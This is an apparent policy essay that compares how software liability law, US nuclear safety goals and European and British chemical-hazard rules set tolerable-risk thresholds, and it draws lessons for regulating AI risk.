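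The Act applies in stages, and its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due a month after the notification. Companies had previously shared such information mainly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its reporting website the day the duty began, but the site can't yet take voluntary reports of near misses (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

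The security requirements themselves apply from 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). From then, a manufacturer must assess its product against them before selling it. Most manufacturers will do this themselves, but outside assessors will check products in some sensitive categories. The Act therefore controls everyday software before it is sold, though it sets no numerical limit on risk. It does not cover medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules.

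The second law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. It replaces the product liability rules of 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It counts both software and electricity as products, but excludes nuclear accidents that international conventions already cover.

Someone who suffers injury, property damage or the loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and licence terms can't exclude the claim. The manufacturer is liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A criminal's part in the harm, such as a hacker exploiting a flaw, doesn't reduce the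 manufacturer's liability.

Several gaps in liability remain. A family can claim if an app wipes its photographs, but a firm cannot claim for lost invoices. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. AI developers might raise this defence if a model had a dangerous ability that no known test could detect. Finland will keep its rule against the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

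National parliaments have to turn the Directive into law, and many were late. By Reed Smith's count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by about September. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), and Austria's government had still not introduced a bill on 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Where a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a company under the Directive itself, and courts have to interpret the old law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

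The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new version, and a leading centre-right member replied that the EU AI Act was enough (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Growth and its costs

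The Clinton administration predicted that internet commerce could reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. American online retail sales alone came to about $1.2 trillion in 2024. Light rules were not the only possible reason for this growth, since the United States also had government-funded research, plenty of venture capital and a large single market. Better evidence comes from places where rules changed. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the start of the EU's data protection law in 2018. In 2022 they estimated that the law drove out about a third of the apps, halved the number of new ones, and in the long run reduced the benefit users got from apps by about a third. Safety rules might have a smaller or larger effect than this privacy law, but the study makes it hard to believe that ex ante duties on software have no downsides.

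Bad software also causes large losses. A 2002 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that software errors cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, about 0.6% of GDP. Users bore $38.3 billion of this, and better testing could have saved about $22 billion of the total. The figures are rough because the researchers extrapolated from surveys of a few industries. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in a day. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion directly and that insurance would cover perhaps 10% to 20% of that.

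Liability would not have prevented all such losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the White House said cost more than $10 billion, spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier, on machines whose owners had not installed the update. Still, a vendor that pays nothing for a flaw has little reason to look for it before release, and the 2002 figures suggest that much of the damage was avoidable.

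Deaths from software are harder to count. Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up computers and demand payment. They estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from 2016 to 2021. That is about 7 to 11 deaths a year among tens of millions of people, well below the 1 in a million a year that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The estimate leaves out younger patients and every other way that software can kill, but the low number helps explain why ordinary software could spread without a limit on deaths. This precedent holds for AI only if AI's worst accidents stay on that scale. They might if AI adds no more bioweapon risk than the internet did, as some people argue.

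## Nuclear power plants

Ordinary software spread without a limit on the deaths it could cause, partly because it caused few. Nobody could assume the same of nuclear reactors, and under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 an American company needed a licence to build and run one. The Act required "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide how safe a reactor had to be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over in 1975, still applies that standard.

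### Licences before numbers

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that, to keep the public safe, it would try to recognise every accident that could release a dangerous amount of radioactive material, make such accidents acceptably unlikely, and rely on containment and isolation if one happened anyway. It could not calculate how unlikely they were, so its engineers picked a few severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required each applicant to show that the plant would cope.

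For reactors cooled by ordinary water, the standard accident case became a clean break in the largest cooling pipe, combined with a loss of outside power and the failure of one piece of safety equipment. Rules issued in 1974 required the emergency cooling to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F. The site had to be large enough that a person at its boundary would receive no more than 25 rem, about as much radiation as 2,500 chest X-rays, in the first two hours after a bad accident.

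These tests rested on the idea of defence in depth, which assumes that any one safeguard may fail. An older NRC paper lists the physical barriers as sealed metal cladding around the fuel, a sealed steel cooling system around the cladding, and a containment building around both. In NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history, Hossein Nourbakhsh acknowledges that the early regulators never directly addressed how safe was safe enough or quantified the risk they were accepting. The first full-scale American station opened in 1957, and more than 50 reactors were running before anyone had a method for estimating a reactor's risk.

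A regulator could copy this approach for AI without choosing a probability. It might describe a hard case, such as a persistent biology graduate who has got past a model's refusals, and require the developer to show that the model still gives that person no serious help with a weapon. Picking the right case is difficult. Nuclear regulators concentrated on the largest pipe break, but the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a small leak.

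### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

In October 1975 the NRC published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. A team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, had tried to calculate how often American reactor cores would melt and how many people the accidents would kill. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap and branches forward through what could happen next. A fault tree starts from a system failure and works back to causes such as a flat battery or a valve somebody left shut.

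With invented numbers, the calculation for a power cut goes like this:

1. The analyst estimates how often the mishap happens. Suppose the plant loses its grid supply once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
2. The event tree branches at each safeguard that must then work. Two backup diesel generators should start, and either is enough. If both fail, the operators must restore power before the water around the fuel boils away.
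3. A fault tree gives the chance of failure at each branch. Suppose a diesel fails to start 8 times in 1,000, breaks down while running 7 times, and is out for maintenance 5 times. Its chance of failure is then 0.02, and the chance that both diesels fail independently is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The analyst adds 0.001 for shared causes that would disable both together, such as a flood or bad fuel, which makes 0.0014.
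4. The analyst multiplies along the branch. If the operators fail to restore power in time once in ten attempts, the sequence has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1, or 0.000007 a year. That is about once in 143,000 years.
5. The analyst does the same for every other mishap on the list and adds up all the branches that end in a damaged core. The sum is the plant's core damage frequency.

A fuller assessment also estimates how much radioactive material would escape from the containment, where the wind would carry it, and how many people would die.

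In this example, shared causes matter more than failures of individual diesels. Without shared causes, the accident would happen once in 500,000 years. The likelihood of shared causes is also the hardest figure to estimate, because plants rarely experience them. In 2011 a tsunami at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant disabled all but one of the backup diesels, and three reactors melted down.

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 for each year a reactor runs. It found that most melts would kill few people, and its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

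In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that the licensing rules focused on. Its estimates of total risk were unreliable, but it identified the main sources of risk better than the rules did.

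The totals remained unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry, describes two stations in Tennessee, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but the ratio fell to two after some recalculation. If a licence had depended on the number, the choice of assumptions could have decided whether Watts Bar opened.

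Engineers can look up how often diesel generators fail, but deliberate misuse of an AI model, like sabotage of a plant, is hard to quantify. Britain's ONR declines to use numbers for sabotage, and the NRC left it out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

### How the NRC chose its goals

Officials had proposed numerical limits on accident frequency before Three Mile Island. In 1973 regulatory staff suggested that an accident serious enough to exceed the radiation doses used in siting decisions should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the regulator's panel of independent expert advisers, proposed the same limit for an accident about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. After Three Mile Island a presidential commission asked the NRC to explain its safety philosophy, and the advisory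 committee drafted a full set of trial goals in 1980.

Like the British bands, the draft gave pairs of numbers, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. The committee also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as much as about 4,000 separate deaths.

The Commission dropped that weighting. It published a proposal in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years from 1983, and issued its final policy in August 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. The policy has two goals in words. Nuclear plants should impose no significant additional risk on any individual, and their risk to society should be comparable to or below that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives, both percentages, show whether a plant meets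 these goals. Engineers convert them into yearly figures as follows:

- **Prompt death.** An American's risk of dying in an accident of any kind was about 5 in 10,000 a year. Reactor accidents may add 0.1% of that for the average person within a mile of the plant, which is 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year.
- **Cancer.** An American's risk of dying of cancer was about 2 in 1,000 a year. A plant may add 0.1% of that for people within ten miles, which is 2 in a million, or 1 in 500,000 a year.

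The Commission chose 0.1% by judgment rather than by formula. It considered the figure low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%. Because the goals are percentages, the risk they allow also depends on unrelated dangers. Drug overdoses have since pushed the American accidental death rate above 6 in 10,000, so recalculating the accident goal would allow a slightly higher risk of death from reactors.

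The distance mattered as much as the percentage. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as a circle with a ten-mile radius. If people lived evenly across that area and all the radiation fell within ten miles of the plant, the average risk would be one twenty-fifth of the average within ten miles.

Neither number limits societal risk in the sense of an FN curve. The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective does not depend on how many people are exposed. A plant near a city and a plant in a desert can both meet it, although an accident at the first could kill many more people. The American regulator licenses reactors because one accident could be a disaster, yet its health objectives limit only the risk to an average person living near a plant. It accounts for the size of a disaster through its qualitative goals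 and through rules that favour thinly populated sites.

### Which numbers bind

Deaths near a plant are hard to calculate, so NRC staff mostly use simpler targets that stand in for the health objectives. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A large early release, meaning a big escape of radiation before people nearby can leave, should happen less than once in 100,000. If releases happened at that rate and each killed one in 20 people within a mile, the annual risk of prompt death there would be 1 in 100,000 × 1 in 20, or 1 in 2 million, which matches the objective. The core damage target also comfortably meets the cancer objective. Even if every melt gave everyone within ten miles a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer, the annual risk would only just reach the limit of 1 in 500,000.

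The 1986 policy suggested a stricter guideline of no more than one large release per million reactor-years. The staff spent years trying to define "large" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

| Standard | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate protection | No number | Required by law |
| Radiation dose to the public | 100 millirem a year | Binding limit |
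| Prompt death within a mile | 1 in 2 million a year | Goal |
| Cancer death within ten miles | 1 in 500,000 a year | Goal |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | Benchmark for NRC staff |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | Benchmark for NRC staff |

A plant that complies with the regulations is presumptively safe enough, whatever its risk assessment shows. According to an NRC staff paper, the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", though it influenced later regulations. In 1990 the Commission decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the numbers to serve as licensing requirements. Its staff use the numbers to judge whether the rules as a whole are strict enough, and when considering whether to make existing plants add a safeguard beyond adequate protection. The NRC can require such a safeguard only if it would improve safety substantially and the benefit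 justifies the cost. The operator of a plant whose core damage frequency is above the benchmark should propose only changes that lower it or leave it unchanged.

Companies designing newer reactors set themselves a core damage target of 1 in 100,000. The Commission welcomed the target but refused to make it a requirement. Applicants for new designs must now submit a risk assessment, but approval does not require any particular result.

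People who want AI developers to meet a numerical risk limit from nuclear power before release, among them Stuart Russell, are therefore asking for more than American law requires of reactors. That could still be right for AI, but it needs its own argument. The history of who chose the nuclear limits also complicates the case made by some critics of AI companies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast AI, where companies largely set their own tolerances, with nuclear power, where they say thresholds came from broad democratic deliberation. Their example, however, is a range recommended by the engineer Chauncey Starr, from an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people per year down to a design target of 1 per 100 million.

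Starr worked for the electricity industry's research institute, and by the NRC's account the advisory committee's draft was the only one anyone formally presented to the Commission. The numbers the NRC did adopt went through two workshops, public comment and a trial period. That is more deliberation than any AI company has offered over its own thresholds, but Congress never voted on the 0.1%, and public hearings on individual plants were never the place to dispute it.

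### The accident record

Five large commercial power reactors have suffered core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year. Counting Fukushima as one accident makes it about 1 in 6,700. Adding the partial melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 makes it about 1 in 2,500. On any of these counts, the rate is higher than the American benchmark of 1 in 10,000.

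The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NRC, which never licensed the Soviet design at Chernobyl or approved the sea wall at Fukushima. American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one large melt. If every plant had exactly met the benchmark, the chance of at least one melt in that time would have been about 39%, so the record is compatible with the benchmark, but also with rates several times higher. The 4,500 or so American reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another melt make a rate as bad as 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year very unlikely, but they are too few to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

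For most of the NRC's targets, the assessment is the only evidence that a plant complies, and the same would be true of a yearly limit on AI-assisted epidemics.

The health objectives also leave out much of the harm from these accidents. About 160,000 people left their homes around Fukushima. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, while local authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. The NRC's objectives cover only deaths from radiation, so the accident would count for very little under them. In 1997, NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land could be a major cost to society, but in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because they couldn't model the contamination well enough. The Commission reconsidered the question after Fukushima and decided in 2013 that economic consequences should not have the same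 regulatory standing as public health.

Japan's government puts the cost of Fukushima at more than 23 trillion yen, around $150 billion at recent exchange rates. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for one accident at about $16 billion. An operator that expected to pay only the capped amount would have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, for the same reason as the firm with £500 million and a £2 billion flaw. This is the best economic argument for licensing reactors before they run, and it holds even if meltdowns are unlikely.

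### Whether the rules cost too much

Critics of nuclear regulation in the United States say it made reactors so expensive that the country burned coal instead. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators kept adding requirements, often to plants already under construction, and that this quadrupled the cost of a plant even after adjusting for inflation. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for decades.

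The health side of this argument is strong. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in the *Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all through air pollution. A 1,000-megawatt plant generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a coal plant of that size would kill about 200 people a year. If 100,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor, the NRC's cancer objective allows 0.2 deaths a year among them, a thousandth as many. The difference would be smaller with cleaner modern coal plants. It would be about a hundredfold if gas replaced the reactor, since Markandya and Wilkinson estimated roughly 3 deaths per terawatt-hour for gas.

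When the NRC's advisory committee proposed a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 terawatt-hours of nuclear power, it cited 10 to 200 deaths from pollution for the same output from coal. The goal that came out of this work was that nuclear power should be no riskier than its competitors. That goal can justify making a reactor safer, but not approving one because the alternative is worse.

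It is harder to show that regulation caused the high prices. Growth in electricity demand fell to less than half its earlier rate after the oil shock of 1973, and high interest rates raised the cost of any project that took ten years to build. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. Some of the supervision was there to satisfy inspectors, though, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management.

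Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that construction costs in South Korea fell over time while American costs climbed. South Korea's rules drew heavily on American ones, but its builders repeated a standard design under a single utility. The two newest American reactors, in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than twice the original estimate of about $14 billion. The NRC had licensed them in 2012, and much of the overrun came from unfinished engineering, badly made parts and the supplier's bankruptcy, although a rule on aircraft impacts had also forced design changes.

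Rules probably account for a real part of the cost of nuclear plants, but nobody has established how much. The numerical safety goals are unlikely to have raised it, since they were adopted after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. The regulatory expense came from engineering rules, which don't specify when a plant is safe enough. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed a sample of risk assessments in 1990, the plants did better than the health objectives required, which the Commission said "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". A numerical goal could have justified relaxing some rules. People who oppose numerical limits on AI because of nuclear power's history may be objecting to the wrong part of the system.

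### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which blamed the NRC's aversion to risk for the shortage of new reactors. It told the agency to rewrite its regulations wholesale within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. Approvals had previously taken several years. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, partly to supply AI data centres.

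The 18 months for the rewrite ran out in November 2026 with the work unfinished. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, had already said in September that it would continue well into 2027, according to Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*. Several pieces are final:

- **Government test data.** An applicant may rely on the Energy Department's or the War Department's earlier approval of a demonstration reactor, and must explain any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC received 136 sets of comments on its draft, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports.
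- **Hearings.** Legal challenges to an application will now run alongside the technical review instead of after it. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) gives a target of about a year for most cases.
- **Expert review.** The advisory committee that drafted the first safety goals will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues. The NRC announced this on 12 November as a direct final rule, a procedure that skips the usual proposal stage unless serious objections arrive (*Newsroom America's NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing (2026)*).

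The larger changes remain proposals. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described a 553-page draft in July as possibly the most consequential in a generation. In September the NRC announced proposals to drop requirements it considers outdated, according to Newsroom America. Separate rules for microreactors, which are small, movable plants built in factories, were still a draft in October, according to the NRC.

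Most of these measures change how fast the NRC works and whose evidence it accepts. The hearings rule, for instance, leaves the standards for applicants unchanged. The proposal on radiation doses goes further. For 50 years, operators have had to keep exposures below fixed limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a requirement related to the British ALARP duty. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model. Under that model, any extra dose, however small, raises the risk of cancer proportionally, though at low doses researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from others.

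The NRC wants to drop the rule that radiation doses be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA) and keep the dose limits, which are 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers. Protection for workers would increase in steps as their doses approached the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes a consultant who calls ALARA a moving target, and Nieh, who says the NRC is only removing ambiguity. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that ALARA already allows trade-offs with cost and that the NRC should improve it. He also objected to a plan to raise a design standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year.

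Workers have more at stake than neighbours. With ALARA in force, their average dose has stayed well below the 5,000 millirem limit. The international recommendation is an average of 2,000, which the NRC once declined to adopt because actual doses were already lower. The legal limit matters much more without ALARA's duty to keep doses below it, and Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, told the Associated Press that the United States may need to match the international limit if ALARA is dropped.

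In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argued that Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly by requiring it to send regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejected this, telling Murphy that the NRC still made and owned its regulatory decisions and would take longer than 18 months to review an application if safety required it.

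## Chemical works

American companies needed a licence for a reactor from the start of the civil nuclear industry. Chemical works, by contrast, had been running for more than a century before governments singled out the most dangerous ones, largely because of three accidents in ten years.

On 1 June 1974 a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable solvent, escaped from a plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire and exploded, killing 28 workers. It was a Saturday, and the offices were nearly empty. Two months earlier the company had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. Its engineers had sketched the pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, and nobody had calculated whether it would withstand the strain. The site held more than 400,000 gallons of flammable liquids, but the local authority had licensed only 8,500.

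In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, and vented a cloud containing dioxin. HSE knew of no deaths from the release, but more than 700 people had to leave their homes, and the company took over a week to tell officials what was in the cloud. In December 1984 water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Gas escaped at night and drifted over the crowded settlements next to the plant. Officials initially counted about 3,800 deaths, and later estimates exceed 15,000.

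Britain set up an expert committee on major hazards after Flixborough. In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive that soon became known as the Seveso Directive. It tightened the directive after Bhopal, and in 1996 it added controls on what may be built near a site. The current version, Seveso III, was adopted in 2012 and has applied since June 2015.

### How the Seveso Directive works

The Directive applies to a site once it holds a set quantity of a dangerous substance. Each listed substance generally has two thresholds. Sites that reach the lower threshold are in the lower tier, and sites that reach the higher one are in the upper tier and have more duties.

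| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, ordinary fertiliser grade | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Ammonium nitrate, rejected material | 10 | 50 |
| Bromine | 20 | 100 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |

The quantities vary widely with the hazard. Fertiliser that has failed a detonation test counts as rejected material, so 50 tonnes of it bring the same duties as 5,000 tonnes of the ordinary grade. The upper-tier quantity is 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, less than 0.5% of what the Bhopal tank held, and one kilogram for the most toxic dioxins. A substance that the Directive doesn't name can still count if laboratory tests put it in a hazard category, because each category has its own quantities. Anything in the most acutely toxic category counts from 5 tonnes.

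Operators divide the amount of each substance by its upper-tier quantity and add up the fractions for substances with the same kind of hazard. If the total is at least 1, the site is in the upper tier, even if it holds less than the upper-tier quantity of every substance. For example, a works with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 50 tonnes of bromine is in the upper tier because 15/25 + 50/100 = 1.1.

A lower-tier operator must notify the authorities and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also write a safety report and an emergency plan for the site, and give the local authorities the information they need to plan for emergencies outside it. The safety report describes the possible major accidents, how likely they are or what would have to go wrong, how far the harm would reach, and what the operator has done to prevent them. The operator of a new site must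 submit the report early enough for officials to respond before operation begins. Inspectors must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, according to Parltrack's summary of the law, *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*. Planners must keep suitable distances between these sites and homes. Authorities must stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

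The Directive requires operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, but it sets no limit on the probability of an accident. Each country decides whether to set a numerical limit, and only some have.

### The British figures

Britain's best-known numbers are in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001. They mark the boundaries between the three bands:

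- **Workers:** a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable.
- **The public:** a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable.
- **Both groups:** a yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Consultants and companies use the same figures. Burnup and Smith, who advise on industrial safety, describe the 2001 document as widely used in industry to set the boundaries between bands.

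HSE first set out these limits for nuclear power stations in 1988, but it based them on the risks of other kinds of work. In the 1992 revision, HSE explained that 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Coal-face workers, roofers and offshore oil workers were near it, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. For the public, HSE divided by ten and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It applied the public limit to "any large industrial plant in any industry". Only new nuclear stations got a stricter benchmark, 1 in 100,000, which the inspector at a public inquiry had proposed.

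The risk limits Britain applies to chemical plants were first set for nuclear plants. But they were based on a comparison with mines, building sites and roads, which are not obviously the right benchmark for either industry.

The limits also "rarely bite", as HSE admitted. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE called the limits guidelines to be used with common sense and expected every operator to follow good industry practice whatever the estimated risk.

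### Canvey Island and the 50 deaths

The figure for large accidents has a different origin. In the 1970s, HSE studied how likely the oil and gas installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, were to cause a disaster in the thousands of homes nearby. The operators made improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. HSE later turned that judgement into a criterion for any single major industrial site, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

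HSE had earlier used the same decision to support a different limit. In 1992 it described an official study of the transport of dangerous substances, which took Canvey to show that 500 deaths at a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year was just tolerable. The 2001 criterion sets the same frequency for 50 deaths. Two limits based on one ministerial decision about one island therefore differ by a factor of ten, which is a reason to doubt that an FN line represents society's settled view.

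HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers the British regulations that apply the Seveso rules, extends the criterion from 50 deaths to other death tolls. It assumes a slope of −1 on the usual logarithmic plot, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as unlikely. On this FN curve, the limit is F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency and N is the number of deaths. For 100 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year.

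HSE has since withdrawn this guidance, which stated more openly than the 2001 document what the limit meant in practice. It called the region above the line "uncomfortably high" and told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where no single person ran a high risk. Operators could make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones when old plant wore out. HSE also estimated that accidents that could harm 50 or more people had a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year at about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites, which would have gone out of business under a strict reading of "intolerable".

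The duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable affected what an operator had to do much more than the British limit on tolerable risk did. Suppose a site just meets that limit, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people. Over 30 years the expected number of deaths is 0.3. The HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so removing the whole risk would be worth about £500,000. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, the highest the guidance mentioned, the operator would have to adopt a measure that removed the risk only if it cost less than about £5 million.

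### Houses near the fence

HSE is stricter about the risk to new neighbours of a hazardous site than to existing ones. When a developer wants to build near a site, HSE advises the planning authority based on the yearly chance that a resident would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which would severely distress most people and could kill the most susceptible. For most housing, it advises against permission when that chance is above 10 in a million and doesn't object when it is below 1 in a million. Between those levels, its advice depends on the size of the development and who would live there.

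The same risk can be tolerable for a family already living beside a chemical works and a reason to refuse planning permission for a new house next door, because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding the works. AI regulators might likewise block the release of a new model over a risk they would tolerate in one that millions of people already use.

A shopper at a supermarket near a chemical works runs a tiny risk, being there for perhaps an hour a week, but an accident on a Saturday could kill hundreds. HSE therefore treated a shop with 300 people at its busiest as equivalent to 30 houses. It didn't calculate how all such decisions together affected the national risk, although it acknowledged that thousands of small additions would eventually matter.

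### The Dutch square

The Netherlands has used a much steeper line for large accidents. Its limit for an industrial site, first used for petroleum gas stations, is F = 0.001/N², so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. For 100 deaths, the limit is 0.001/10,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

| Deaths in one accident, at least | British limit per year | Dutch limit per year |
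|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch limit is 10 × N times stricter than the British one, where N is the number of deaths, so at 100 deaths it is a thousand times stricter. Most of the disagreement is about aversion to disasters. An accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each on the British line, where frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is constant, and as much as 10,000 such accidents on the Dutch line.

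There is a case for giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people. A disaster can empty a town, overwhelm its hospitals and destroy confidence in the people who were supposed to prevent it, and HSE gave similar reasons why people take one accident with many deaths more seriously than the same number of separate deaths. HSE's advisers nonetheless left the weighting out of the transport study, and later HSE guidance preferred the plain expected number of deaths because research had questioned the weighting. The objection is that money spent on making a rare disaster even rarer could save more people elsewhere. In the example above, moving the site from the British line to the Dutch one would prevent almost 0.3 expected deaths over 30 years, so British inspectors could justify spending at most about £5 million, even if the necessary work cost £100 million.

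The Dutch limit was also only guidance for local authorities, who could exceed it if they explained why. The binding rule concerned individual risk and barred new homes wherever a site would give a resident more than a 1 in a million chance per year of being killed. The squared formula has mattered less since January 2024, when a new planning law began to deal with large accidents mainly through zones around each site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could endanger people indoors.

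Neither line was drawn for anything like AI. HSE warned that its criterion might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and applying such lines to human extinction extends them much further.

### The United States

American law has no counterpart to either line. After Bhopal, and a smaller leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia in 1985, Congress required communities to plan for chemical emergencies. In 1990 it told two agencies to write rules for preventing them. One of them, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires companies to analyse the hazards of a process, write operating procedures, train staff and review changes before making them. Such a review might well have identified the problem with the pipe at Flixborough.

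The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects the public through its Risk Management Program, which covers about 12,000 sites. An operator files a plan with a five-year accident history, an emergency programme and a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the operator assumes that the largest vessel empties in ten minutes, then calculates how far a dangerous concentration would travel and how many people live within that distance. Nobody has to estimate how likely such a release is or keep its probability below a limit.

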